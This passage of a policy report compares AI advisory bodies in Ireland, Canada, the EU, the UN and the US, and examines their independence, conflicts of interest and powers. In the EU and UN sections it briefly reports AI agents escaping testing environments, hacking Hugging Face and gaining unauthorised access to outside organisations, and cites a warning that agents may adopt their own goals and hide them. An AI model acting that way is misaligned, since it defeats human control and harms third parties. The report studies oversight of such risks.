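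It also warns that keeping a "human in the loop", a common safeguard, leaves the doctor who signs off a diagnosis responsible in name only if the software has in practice already settled it. The article therefore calls for rules that protect the points at which a person makes the decision, including limits on what AI may do by itself. It is a friendly account, since Lawrence sat on the commission and leads ai@cam, Cambridge University's AI programme. Protecting those decisions would be difficult for the MHRA, which can demand evidence from a manufacturer but has much less control over what a tired doctor does with a draft note at the end of a shift.

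The MHRA planned to publish the new framework in 2026, which left it less than four months after the report. It can put some recommendations into guidance itself, but changes to the law on medical devices need ministers and Parliament. In its description of the commission, the agency does not promise to answer each recommendation or explain why it rejects one. Without this, doctors, patients and manufacturers will have to compare the report with the eventual rules to find out how much of the advice the agency took.

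## The AI advisory councils of Ireland and Canada

Britain's AI Council met for the last time in June 2023. That summer Ireland advertised for members of a new AI advisory council, and in October 2026 the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, appointed a National Council on Artificial Intelligence. Each government chose the members itself. The Irish council has published enough advice to compare with what ministers did afterwards. The Canadian council is two months old, so there is little to judge yet except its design.

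### Ireland's open call

Anyone with relevant experience of working in Ireland could apply to join the Irish council. The Department of Enterprise, Trade and Employment's *Call for Expressions of Interest* (2023) sought people from academia, business, law, security, the social sciences, economics and civil society. The council would answer requests from government, advise on subjects it chose for its own work plan, and speak to the public, for example in media interviews, to demystify AI and promote trustworthy uses of it.

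A junior minister appointed the members for two years. The chair, Patricia Scanlon, had founded a speech-recognition company and was already the national AI Ambassador. In a January 2024 answer to the Oireachtas, the Irish parliament, the government described the council as a source of expert advice and "not a consultative or a representative forum". Members would therefore speak for themselves rather than for their employers.

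The department provided a secretariat but expected the council to write its own papers. Members received no pay and were supposed to give between 5 and 15 days a year. Even if all 15 eventual members had given the maximum, the total would have been 225 days, about what one full-time employee works in a year. The department still wanted the council to respond quickly to new issues in any area of AI policy.

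The call did not commit the government to publishing or answering the advice, and it did not ask candidates to declare their financial interests. The department had planned for seven to nine members but appointed 14 in January 2024, including an in-house lawyer at OpenAI, as reported in Irish Legal News' *Lawyers appointed to new AI Advisory Council*. A second call that November brought the number to 15.

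### What the Irish council advised

The AI Advisory Council's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Advisory Council* (2025) lists the four papers the council had online by May 2025: a general report and papers on education, the creative sector and facial recognition by the police. The council also posted minutes of its meetings, which took place about every three months. PRII (2025), the Irish public relations institute, noted that the council presented its general report to two ministers and sent it to the Taoiseach, the prime minister.

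The best part of the AI Advisory Council's February 2025 report deals with facial recognition. The council left politicians to decide whether the police should use it and set conditions in case they said yes. Parliament would have to define the permitted uses in primary legislation. Independent experts would have to test any system in Irish policing conditions and on all demographic groups before the police bought or used it, and regular audits would follow. Anyone could later check whether the government had met these conditions.

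Much of the council's other advice is vague. The council asked the government to "consider" a law against deepfakes of people who have not consented, and whether copyright law was equipped for AI. A minister could meet both requests by considering the issues and taking no further action.

The chapters on business raise a different problem, which is that some council members had roles at companies that could benefit from the recommendations. The council recommended better incentives for investors in AI start-ups, faster public funding, and preferential access to valuable public data for AI firms based in Ireland or the EU or doing significant research there. At least three members ran or chaired technology companies that sold AI products. The council also wanted Ireland to expand its electricity supply so that it could host more data centres for AI. One member led AI policy for Europe, the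 Middle East and Africa at Amazon Web Services, which operates data centres in Ireland.

This may all have been good advice, and entrepreneurs know how slowly grants arrive. But readers cannot tell how much these members shaped the report, because it does not show who drafted each chapter or whether anyone with an interest recused themselves. The Dutch petition proposed giving no individual company a seat, which would have avoided some of this problem.

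### Did the advice change anything?

The most likely effect of the council's advice is the creation of the AI Office of Ireland. The council called for a dedicated office to give the government a central point of authority on AI, and 17 months later the Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Act 2026 established one as an independent statutory body. The Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment's *Minister Burke approves appointment of members to Oifig IS na hÉireann Board* (2026) lists the office's tasks, which include coordinating the regulators that enforce the EU AI Act, giving them access to technical expertise, and promoting the use of AI.

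The EU act already required Ireland to name a single point of contact, and the minister's announcement did not credit the council with the idea. But Ireland could have given the job to an existing regulator, so the council may have influenced the choice of a separate office. Only the officials' own papers could show whether it did. The council's proposal for a public "AI Observatory" with up-to-date data on jobs, skills and investment would be a better test of its influence, because no EU law requires one.

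The council's members have had a clearer influence than its reports. Two of them, the law professor Deirdre Ahern and the computer scientist Alan Smeaton, joined the seven-person board of the AI Office, where board members serve for five years, according to Irish Legal News' *Mary Doyle takes the helm at AI Office of Ireland*. A few months earlier, Ahern and another council member, Barry O'Sullivan, had joined a new National Science Advice Forum, according to the ADAPT Centre's *Minister Lawless appoints first members of new National Science Advice Forum* (2026). A small country has few such specialists, so it makes sense for ministers to appoint them repeatedly. An adviser who annoys a minister may therefore lose several later appointments, although there is no sign that this risk affected anyone's advice.

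The council's future is unclear. In August 2026 the enterprise minister called Ahern and Smeaton "former members", which could mean that the two had left or the council had ended with its two-year term. The latest minutes on its page date from September 2025. In October 2026 the government planned a cabinet committee on AI, chaired by the Taoiseach, according to The Irish Times' *Taoiseach to chair new Cabinet AI committee on regulation and impact* (2026). The committee could give AI more weight in government, but it would have to get independent advice from elsewhere.

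### NPHET and the clash of October 2020

Irish ministers had already disagreed publicly with their advisers. The health department set up the National Public Health Emergency Team (NPHET) in January 2020 to lead the response to COVID-19. Tony Holohan, the department's chief medical officer, chaired it. Most of its roughly 40 members were doctors, health officials and managers from the health service and other public agencies. It also had some academics, including Philip Nolan, a physiologist and university president who led the modelling. NPHET was therefore only partly independent of government. Its job did not include advising on the economy.

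In September 2020 the government published a plan with five levels of restrictions. On Sunday 4 October, with most of the country at Level 2, NPHET recommended Level 5 everywhere for four weeks. Level 5 would have closed most shops and kept people close to home. The recommendation leaked to the press that evening, before the cabinet had considered it.

The government rejected NPHET's proposal the next day and moved the whole country to Level 3. Ministers worried about jobs, businesses and people's mental health, and hospitals were still coping. Leo Varadkar, the deputy prime minister and a former doctor, said on television that NPHET had not thought the proposal through or consulted the government beforehand, and that its members would not be the ones to lose their jobs.

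Varadkar's complaint about consultation was fair, since a cabinet needs more than a night to prepare a national lockdown. But infections kept rising, and NPHET asked for Level 5 again on 15 October. Four days later the government agreed to six weeks of it, with schools open. By then new cases had more than doubled. This suggests NPHET had read the trend correctly, but not that an earlier Level 5 would have done more good than harm, since NPHET had not estimated the harm. Ministers overruled NPHET again when they reopened restaurants before Christmas.

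NPHET could not compel the government to do anything. Its influence came from a recommendation everyone could understand, a chairman the public knew from regular briefings, and daily case figures that soon showed whether infections were rising or falling. Holohan was also a permanent official, so a minister could not let his appointment lapse. The AI council had none of these advantages. If the government had rejected its call for an observatory, no figures published two weeks later would have shown whether that was a mistake.

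### Canada's National Council on AI

Carney launched the Canadian council on 2 October 2026. According to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Prime Minister Carney launches new National Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), it will give "independent, practical advice" on how the national strategy, AI for All, should develop. The subjects it will advise on include faster AI adoption, "national champions" (large Canadian AI companies) and computing infrastructure under Canadian control, as well as safety, the protection of democracy and a fair share of the benefits for everyone.

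The council advises the prime minister, and ministers remain accountable for decisions. It has the support of a small team in the Privy Council Office, the department that serves the prime minister and cabinet. BNN Bloomberg's *Prime Minister Mark Carney to take 'active role'* (2026) reported that Carney will take an active part in setting the council's agenda. His office explained that government has to match the speed of AI, and that he would concentrate on areas where departments' responsibilities overlap.

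That is a sensible reason, since only a prime minister can make departments cooperate. A council that works on his questions is also likely to have its reports read. But the announced mandate does not include a right to advise on other subjects, a right the Irish council had. If members thought faster adoption was making hospitals less safe, they might have to persuade Carney to put the matter on the agenda before they could advise him on it.

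The strategy leaves them limited room for such a view because it aims to raise AI adoption from just over 12 per cent to 60 per cent by 2034 (Dino, 2026, *Prime Minister launches national council to advise government on AI transformation*).

The announced mandate also includes no duty to publish advice and no rules on conflicts of interest. Several members have interests that such rules would cover. Nichols (2026), in *Federal government launches new national AI council*, identifies two members, Jordan Jacobs and Ajay Agrawal, as co-founders of investment firms, and both firms run large AI funds. Advice on which companies should become national champions could affect the value of their investments. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited researchers in AI, founded LawZero, a safety organisation that receives money from the Canadian government. Valérie Pisano heads Mila, a research institute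 that was negotiating for new federal funding. Gillian Hadfield, a specialist in AI governance, works part-time at Google and advised OpenAI from 2018 to 2023, according to Dino.

Excluding everyone with such ties would remove most of the council's knowledge of AI. But members need to know when to declare an interest and when to leave the room, and outsiders need a way to check that they did. Some members will have duties through their other jobs, as Thomas Pitfield does under the Senate's ethics code, but those rules were not written for this council.

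### Canada's earlier advisers

The government says the new council will build on its predecessors, not replace them. The Advisory Council on Artificial Intelligence, created in 2019, still advises the industry minister, and its working groups have reported on commercialising AI and on public awareness. *Meeting summaries*, from the industry department (ISED), shows that the council has posted summaries of its meetings since November 2021. According to ISED, the AI Strategy Task Force, appointed in September 2025, submitted recommendations for the new strategy and finished its work after the launch in June 2026. Agrawal, then on the task force, proposed ambitious "moonshot" projects, and Patrick Pichette wanted Canada to become the cheapest place in the world for safe data centres. Rdnewsnow reported that critics thought the group advising Ottawa relied too much on industry's point of view.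 Public debate has since moved towards safety.

### Who sits on the two councils

The tables below list each member once, by main field and by main employer. The Irish data cover the council's membership after November 2024 and come from the biographies in the Department of Enterprise, Trade and Employment's *Membership of the AI Advisory Council*. The Canadian data come mainly from Nichols and BNN Bloomberg. Retired members appear under their last main job.

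| Field | Ireland (15) | Canada (13) |
|---|---|---|
| Computing, data and cybersecurity | 9: Birhane, Blanchfield, Leavy, Marchesotti, Murphy, O'Sullivan, Riordan, Scanlon, Smeaton | 2: Bengio, Fidler |
| Law | 3: Ahern, Redmond, Scannell | 1: Hadfield |
| Economics, business and finance | 1: Ruane | 8: Agrawal, Graham, Jacobs, Lamarre, Pichette, Pisano, Vachon, Zatlyn |
| Government and public policy | 1: Rubel | 2: Pitfield, Thomas |
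| Industrial relations and communications | 1: Harbor | 0 |

| Employer | Ireland (15) | Canada (13) |
|---|---|---|
| University or research institute | 6: Ahern, Birhane, Leavy, O'Sullivan, Ruane, Smeaton | 5: Agrawal, Bengio, Fidler, Hadfield, Pisano |
| Company, bank or investor | 8: Blanchfield, Marchesotti, Murphy, Redmond, Riordan, Rubel, Scanlon, Scannell | 5: Graham, Jacobs, Lamarre, Vachon, Zatlyn |
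| Government or parliament | 0 | 3: Pichette, Pitfield, Thomas |
| Trade union | 1: Harbor | 0 |

Some of these placements are debatable. Abeba Birhane and Susan Leavy study the social effects of AI as well as the technology. Agrawal and Sanja Fidler have university posts but have also founded companies, and counting them under business instead would give Canada three members from research and seven from business.

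The difference in fields is large enough to remain after such changes. Most of the Irish members know the technology first-hand, while most of the Canadians have managed or financed large organisations. The Canadian council should be better at judging whether a plan for data centres can raise enough money. It has fewer people who could question a developer's safety tests, though Bengio and Hadfield know the subject unusually well.

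The Canadian council is also closer to the government. Pitfield was Carney's principal secretary, Jody Thomas was a national security adviser, and Pichette has his seat because he runs the government's new Digital Transformation Agency. They can say what departments are able to deliver, but Pichette, like the officials on the Dutch NDS-Raad, is poorly placed to criticise work he leads.

### The complaint about civil society

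Soon after the launch, the campaign AI by All objected in an open letter, *Canada's National AI Council Must Include Civil Society*, that none of the 13 members clearly represents civil society and that no seat is designated for labour, disabled people, young people or Indigenous peoples. The campaign also pointed to gaps in the council's knowledge of social policy, young people's mental health and the environment.

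The point about knowledge is more persuasive. Carney's office had justified the council by saying that AI requires an increasingly wide range of expertise, and then gave eight of the 13 seats to people from economics, business and finance. A seat for every affected group would be harder to defend on an expert body, because it would turn the council into a large version of the representative forum that Ireland had deliberately avoided. The letter's demand for Indigenous participation is based on constitutional rights, and is for a separate process between governments that would not depend on anyone's expertise in AI.

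The government can point to the other advisory groups it has already appointed on labour and culture. But the prime minister does not help set their agenda, so trade unions may reasonably doubt that these groups' advice will carry the same weight.

### If the government ignores the advice

Neither council can require the government to respond to its advice, but the Irish council could repeat its advice in public. It had its own work plan, it published its papers and minutes, and speaking to the media was part of its job, although the department intended the media work mainly to build trust in AI. If the police had bought a facial recognition system without independent tests, Scanlon could have read out the council's recommendation on the radio. The minister would not have had to respond, and could have declined to reappoint her when her term ended.

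The Canadian members would have to act mostly as individuals. Bengio can easily publish his opinion in a newspaper, and Pitfield can speak in the Senate. Several members could resign together, as the Polish doctors did in 2022. But they would then lose their access to Carney, and members who expect to advise him again soon have good reason to keep a disagreement private. Unless the council starts publishing its advice, Canadians may not find out if he rejects any of it.

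## The scientific panels of the EU and the United Nations on AI

Neither the Irish nor the Canadian council can make its government look into a particular AI model. The European Union's scientific panel on AI comes closer, because the AI Act lets it send the European Commission a formal warning, which the Commission's staff must assess within two weeks. A national government could copy most of the rules behind this power. The United Nations' scientific panel on AI can only publish, so its influence depends on whether people believe it is independent. In 2026, critics argued publicly that it had not given them enough reason to believe this.

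### How the Commission chose 60 experts

The AI Act itself created the EU panel, so the Commission cannot abolish it alone. Most of the detailed rules are in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), which the Commission adopted with the backing of a committee of member states and could amend without a vote in the European Parliament. The panel's existence and its right to warn are therefore better protected than its voting rules or its members' pay.

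The European Commission took applications for the EU's scientific panel on AI until 14 September 2025 from people with a doctorate or equivalent experience. On 1 June 2026 it appointed 60 members, the most the regulation allows, to renewable two-year terms. Each EU country, along with Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein, gets one to three seats if it has suitable applicants. Citizens of these countries must fill at least four-fifths of the panel.

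The members include Miles Brundage and Charlotte Stix, who had both proposed public institutions on AI. The members nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an Irish researcher on AI risk, as chair. The European Commission describes the group as "leading technical experts" in fields such as testing models, cyberattacks and measuring computing power. The group includes some lawyers and philosophers, but its job is narrower than that of the council that Dutch experts asked for.

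During their term, members may not work for an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. They must declare their interests and any relevant interests of close relatives, and the secretariat publishes the declarations. The ban does not cover past employment, so Brundage could join although he had worked at OpenAI until 2024. The regulation also sets no cooling-off period, so members may join a developer as soon as they leave the panel.

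The Commission can dismiss a panel member who breaks the rules on independence or confidentiality, but the regulation gives it no power to dismiss one for unwelcome advice. Members of the American vaccine committee, ACIP, had no such protection in 2025. The Commission still decides who gets a second term, so a member who wants one has some reason to avoid giving advice it would dislike.

The European Commission also controls the panel's staff and much of its work. The secretariat comes from the Commission's research service and its AI Office, which enforces the rules on general-purpose models. The Commission chooses members for particular tasks after consulting the chair. It pays them for work the AI Office has requested, but the regulation provides no fee for work they start themselves, including warning about a dangerous model.

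National regulators can ask for the panel's help in enforcing the AI Act, but only through the AI Office. The Office decides within two weeks whether the request is necessary and proportionate, taking into account other countries' need for the experts. If it agrees, the Commission assigns two contributors and a rapporteur, who leads the work. This could be valuable to a country like Ireland, where ministers keep appointing the same few specialists.

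### The qualified alert

The AI Act calls the formal warning a "qualified alert". According to the European Commission's online edition of *Article 90*, the panel may send one if it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a "concrete identifiable risk" at EU level or meets the Act's conditions for a model with systemic risk.

The second ground mainly concerns classification. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), a model meets the conditions if it has high-impact capabilities, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The law presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic calculations). Developers of models that meet the conditions must assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from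 attackers.

"Reason to suspect" is a deliberately low standard of proof, because the system is meant to give early warning. Under it, the scientists advising on BSE in 1989 could have sent an alert without evidence that the disease infected people, as long as they could say what the risk was and why they suspected it.

Any member can start preparing an alert. If at least three members ask, the chair can have the secretariat organise a public-record hearing with outside witnesses. The alert must identify a contact at the company, describe the facts and give the panel's reasons. Members can add anything else they consider relevant, including information they gathered themselves.

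At least 31 of the 60 members, a majority, must then vote for it. Not voting therefore has the same effect as voting no, unless the panel's rules of procedure allow a "silence procedure", in which members who raise no objection by a deadline count as agreeing.

The panel sends the alert through a secure channel, and the AI Office has two weeks to deal with it. If the office asks for more information, the two weeks start once it has everything. After informing the AI Board, which represents the member states, the office can demand documents from the company, evaluate the model itself or ask the company to take measures. A rapporteur and two contributors from the panel advise on what to do. If the office takes no action, it closes the alert.

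The Commission must therefore consider an alert but does not have to act on it, because Article 90 provides only that it "may" use its powers. The introductory text reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 163* has stronger wording, describing alerts that "trigger follow-ups, such as investigations", but a recital explains a law and does not itself create duties.

| | Qualified alert | Request for company documents | National regulator's request for help |
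|---|---|---|---|
| Who starts it | Any member of the panel | The rapporteur for a task | The regulator |
| Support needed on the panel | Majority (31 of 60) | One third (20 of 60) | None |
| Time for the AI Office to respond | Two weeks | Two weeks | Two weeks |
| Must the AI Office give reasons for refusing? | The regulation does not require it | Yes, to the panel | Yes, to the regulator |

Oddly, the AI Office has to explain why it will not obtain a document, but not why it has closed a warning about a dangerous model. One possible defence is that investigators do not normally have to justify leaving a tip alone. But these warnings would come from at least 31 experts whom the Commission itself selected, and a short explanation would reveal little.

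### Access to company documents

The panel cannot demand anything from a company itself, but unlike Britain's AI Security Institute, it can ask an authority with the legal power to do so. The rapporteur has to show that the panel could not do its task without the documents it seeks, and that the request goes no further than necessary. If the AI Office agrees, it can prepare a decision for the Commission, which sends the demand to the company.

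Only the rapporteur and the contributors may read the requested material, and only for a limited time. The rapporteur must first promise to use it for the stated purpose and explain how the group will keep it safe. The AI Office can still withhold the material if it foresees a security risk.

If an alert depended on confidential documents, three of the panel's 60 members might have read them, and the other 57 would have to vote based on their colleagues' description. Developers have secrets worth protecting, and 60 part-time experts across Europe and beyond would find it hard to keep them. But three readers is very few for a question on which experts from different fields, such as a biologist and a security engineer, may disagree.

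Only a rapporteur appointed by the secretariat can request the evidence, so members who start an alert on their own may need the AI Office's cooperation before they can ask for it.

### What changed after the draft

The Commission's draft required a qualified majority for an alert. In November 2024, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, objected in its *EU Scientific Panel Feedback* (2024) that this threshold was unnecessarily high for a warning that does not automatically lead to action, and could cause deadlock while models developed quickly. The final text requires only a simple majority. The institute may have helped bring about this change, but the Commission also had other comments to consider.

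The institute had less success with openness. It wanted the panel to publish its alerts without identifying the model or company, and the AI Office to publish a summary of its decision on each one. The final regulation requires neither. The secretariat must publish the panel's opinions and recommendations, while protecting confidential business information and the EU's "strategic interests", but the list of documents it must publish does not include alerts. A member who thought the AI Office had wrongly closed an alert would also have to be careful what they said in public, because the Commission can dismiss experts who reveal confidential information.

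A duty to publish alerts could do harm if an alert described a weakness that attackers could use. The institute's proposal largely dealt with this by leaving out the names. Outsiders could see whether the AI Office was ignoring its experts even from a yearly count of alerts sent and closed.

### The incidents of summer 2026

The EU panel's power to send alerts took effect on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 90*. Incidents suitable for an alert had already occurred that summer. An OpenAI agent had escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), citing Euronews, reported that both companies volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal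 requests for information.

Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, told the panel about the first requests at a special meeting on 9 October. Members then contributed questions to the AI Office's requests. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the office asked the companies about every case in which a model had broken out of containment, including whether it had affected the EU and what they had changed as a result. The members' questions were useful, but the Commission had begun its enquiries without an alert.

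The Commission did not mention any alert in its accounts of the panel's work up to 25 November. There had probably been none, but this is not certain because nobody has to announce an alert.

An alert about such an incident might also run into a legal problem. Constantin reported that lawyers think the AI Act's research exemption covers testing. If they are right, the panel could warn about a model that misbehaves in a company's laboratory, but the Commission might be unable to act until the company released it. By then the model could already have done damage, as happened to Hugging Face.

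The Commission also needs people who can follow up an alert. In July the AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). An open letter summarised in Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026) complained that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations and asked the EU to build the capacity to check them.

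### A separate forum for interest groups

The AI Act gives companies and campaigners their own body, the Advisory Forum. Agence Europe's *European Commission sets up independent experts to support application of EU rules* (2026) reports that the forum has 174 members from industry, civil society and academia. EU agencies for fundamental rights and cybersecurity have a permanent role, as do the bodies that write technical standards (era.gv.at's *Commission sets up expert bodies to strengthen AI Act enforcement*, 2026).

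In November 2026 the forum elected two co-chairs. The European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting* lists Laura Lázaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe, for the non-commercial members, and Catarina Santos Nunes of the Portuguese AI company Starkdata, for the commercial ones. Neither has to claim to be neutral, and the arrangement is neater than the Dutch petition's, which gave civil society seats on the expert council and companies none. The drawback is that a patients' organisation in the forum cannot vote on an alert, even if it was the first to notice that a model was harming people.

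### The UN panel and the governments

The General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. In February 2026 it voted 117 to 2 to approve 40 members from the secretary-general's shortlist. The United States, home to most of the leading AI companies, voted against.

Governments argued over their influence on the UN's AI panel before it had any members. According to Tony Oweke's *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, developing countries wanted more say in nominating experts and a light link through which governments could guide the panel's administration, but richer countries fiercely opposed any such link. Oweke negotiated for a bloc of 134 developing countries, so his account comes from one side of the dispute. Both positions are understandable, because a panel chosen purely on scientific reputation would draw heavily on a few rich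 countries, while governments that nominate experts can choose loyal ones.

Governments could not agree on detailed principles for the UN's AI panel, so they adopted a vague resolution without rules of procedure. At the IPCC, the UN's climate panel, a plenary of all member states sets the rules on conflicts of interest, drafting and approval. At the AI panel, these rules are set by the two co-chairs, Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, and up to three vice-chairs. This gives governments less opportunity to interfere, but it also means that the experts write the rules on their own conflicts of interest.

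The panel also works much faster than the IPCC, whose assessments take six or seven years, partly because governments approve the summary for policymakers line by line. The AI panel must report every year and can publish shorter briefs in between, with less scientific scrutiny. A seven-year cycle would be too slow for AI, so some loss of scrutiny is probably unavoidable.

Governments agreed more easily that the panel should be independent of big technology companies. Yet Oweke counts four members, out of 40, whose main jobs are at such companies in the United States. The EU bars employees of AI providers from its own panel, a rule that would almost certainly have excluded these four.

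### Independence asserted but not shown

The UN panel launched its preliminary report on 1 July 2026. A week later, five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden argued in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) that the report left readers to take the panel's independence on trust. They accepted that members serve in a personal capacity and said they had found no evidence of capture.

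The report named Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund whose wealth comes from the technology sector, as the panel's funders. It did not give the amounts or conditions of the funding or include declarations of members' interests. The European Medicines Agency, by contrast, has a searchable database of its experts' declarations. The IPCC keeps such declarations confidential, but a standing committee reviews them.

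Tucker and colleagues also objected to how the panel presented disagreement. Its mandate covers both consensus and dispute among scientists, but its report presented a broad consensus with the remark that "no member endorses every point". Readers could not tell which points members had disputed or how many had disagreed, a problem British ministers also had with SAGE's minutes.

Another objection was that the report relied heavily on figures from developers and people close to them for its claims about what AI can do, despite its own warning that developers carry out many safety assessments of their own systems. The panel may have had little choice, since it has no power to obtain other evidence, but it could have explained how far it trusted those figures and why.

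Tucker and colleagues were less convincing about the choice of subjects. They noted that the report gave more space to frontier AI and catastrophic risk than to the everyday harms of existing systems, and that this matched the research interests of some prominent members. They conceded that they could not tell whether this was bias or a considered judgement that these risks are the most urgent, so they wanted the panel to publish its method for choosing topics. Their complaint that the report undervalued existing rules such as the AI Act is a disagreement about policy.

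They wanted the panel to publish its methods, records of its discussions and competing views, and to set up a conflict-of-interest committee that could make members step aside. They asked the UN and its member states to pool the funding so that no donor could be linked to a particular output. They also asked them to separate the scientific work from the secretariat. The secretariat sits in the UN's digital technology office, which has its own policies to promote. Oweke writes that governments had not wanted the secretariat there.

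Dignum also had an interest, which she declared. She had served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel, so her criticism is harder to dismiss as hostility to the idea.

### The September brief and the funding ties

On 21 September the UN Scientific Panel on AI published its first brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), on the OpenAI agents that had broken into Hugging Face. According to the brief, stopping those agents gave no assurance that people could control more capable ones. It separated what had happened from what might happen later, and did not predict a severe loss of control. The panel released it within months of the incident, as an advance unedited version, while world leaders were in New York for the General Assembly.

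Four days later, the British news site Byline Times reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, companies it had assessed (Ahmed, 2026). In response, the UN acknowledged "conflicts" of interest.

A tie to a company's donor or investor is more remote than a job at the company, and it does not show that anyone changed a finding. The brief was critical of OpenAI. It blamed neglected security practices and raised the more serious worry that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and hide what they do. But donors could influence a panel without making it more lenient towards a company. Those who worry about catastrophic risk could draw its attention towards that subject, which is closer to what the Umeå researchers had questioned.

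Whether or not the ties were significant, the UN would have been in a stronger position if it had published them when it appointed the members. Journalists can look up an EU panel member's declaration and argue about whether an interest matters, but the UN had to respond to an exposé about whether interests existed at all. Less than three months earlier, Tucker and colleagues had told the UN how to avoid such an exposé.

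### The International AI Safety Report

Governments already had another source of international scientific advice in the International AI Safety Report, which they commissioned at the Bletchley Park summit in 2023 and which Bengio also chairs. Its first full edition came out in January 2025 and its second in February 2026, each with contributions from about a hundred experts. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated people to its advisory panel, but the writers had the final say over the text.

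The report describes what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how well the known safeguards work, but it doesn't recommend policy. Governments that disagree about regulation can therefore use the same evidence more easily. The UN panel has come closer to judging policy. According to Tucker and colleagues, its preliminary report found existing governance inadequate for frontier models.

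A report that avoids recommendations is still not neutral, because somebody chooses its subject. The safety report concentrates on general-purpose AI, so it offers little help to a police force with doubts about an older face-matching tool. A national council could start from the international evidence and use its limited time to work out what its government should do in response.

A government should also check how independent its sources are of one another. Bengio chairs the safety report, co-chairs the UN panel and sits on both the EU panel and Canada's new council. Each involves many other people, and he is an obvious person to invite. But if all four warn of the same danger, the government should not count them as four independent opinions.

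## How the United States takes expert advice on advanced AI

The United States voted against the UN's panel, but it has had its own AI committee, the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC), since 2022. NAIAC has a statutory basis and a broad mandate, yet it played no visible part in the government's main decisions on frontier models in 2026, which officials made mostly in private.

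### A committee with no meetings scheduled

The National AI Initiative Act of 2020 required the commerce secretary to set up a committee to advise the president on AI. In 2022 the Department of Commerce chose the first 27 members from public nominations. They came from universities, companies, non-profits and civil society. The department added four more in September 2024, for three-year terms renewable once, according to ExecutiveGov's *Commerce Department Names New National AI Advisory Committee Members* (2024).

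The committee was productive at first. It produced two annual reports, the first of which proposed 24 actions (NAIAC, 2024). It also held public meetings and put the videos online, and a subcommittee worked on police use of AI. On 28 January 2025, eight days after Donald Trump returned to office, the members approved a draft report with advice for the new administration in ten areas. They hoped it would start a dialogue with the administration's AI leadership (Akin Gump, *NIST NAIAC Issues Draft Recommendations on AI Policy Issues*, 2025).

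There is little public sign of that dialogue. The committee's web page, *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC)*, was still inviting nominations when the standards institute NIST updated it on 22 July 2026. But no meetings were scheduled, and people had to send an e-mail to find out who the current members were.

The 2020 act makes NAIAC hard to abolish, but a government that does not want its advice can stop calling meetings. The statutory council in the Dutch petition would have the same weakness unless its law set how often it must meet and how soon ministers must fill empty seats.

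Creating a board by statute does not necessarily protect its members either. Congress created the National Science Board in 1950 to advise the president and Congress and to guide the National Science Foundation, which funds research. In April 2026 its members received an e-mail, sent on Trump's behalf, that ended their appointments "effective immediately" (OPB's *Trump administration fires independent board overseeing the National Science Foundation* (2026)).

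### Executives, testers and officials

The president's science council, PCAST, also advises on AI. *POTUS Appoints Pam Bondi To Artificial Intelligence Council* (Singh, 2026) reports that its chairs are David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, and Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, and that big technology companies are well represented. In May 2026 Trump added Pam Bondi, whom he had dismissed as attorney general about a month earlier. A lawyer can be useful on such a council, but her appointment suggests that knowledge of science or AI was not the only criterion. The physics organisation AIP found the membership more narrowly focused on technology development than before, whereas in 2021 the White House had stressed that members' fields ranged from ecology and immunology to social science.

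The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, has most of the government's publicly known experience in testing frontier models. It was called the AI Safety Institute until 2025. Anthropic and OpenAI have let it test models before release since 2024, and other leading developers later did the same, according to the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank.

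CAISI's staff are experts, but they are not independent of the government. In 2026 the centre announced new testing agreements with developers but soon had to take the announcement down because the White House was still working on its AI order, a source told Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026). The staff would probably also struggle to publish a test result that embarrassed the president.

The newest body is the Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on 4 October 2026. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. The other members named in the Associated Press's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the government's personnel office. They report to Trump and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

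This is a committee of officials, so it resembles Britain's AI Taskforce more than SAGE. Trump said it would reach out to AI companies, consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations, but being consulted does not give them a seat or a right to publish. The Federal Advisory Committee Act's open-meeting rules do not cover groups made up entirely of federal employees.

By December the force had gone beyond coordinating and given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Auditors could bring expertise that the government's own bodies lack. But an auditor whom a developer chooses and pays has a conflict of interest, and the public will benefit only if the findings are published.

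### The order of 2 June

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. The White House responded on 2 June with Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order gave officials 60 days to set up two things.

The order provided for a classified process to measure models' hacking abilities and set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US intelligence agency for communications and codes, decides which models cross that threshold after consulting other officials. The order also provided for a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", whom the developer and the government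 would choose together. The order states that this part does not authorise compulsory licensing.

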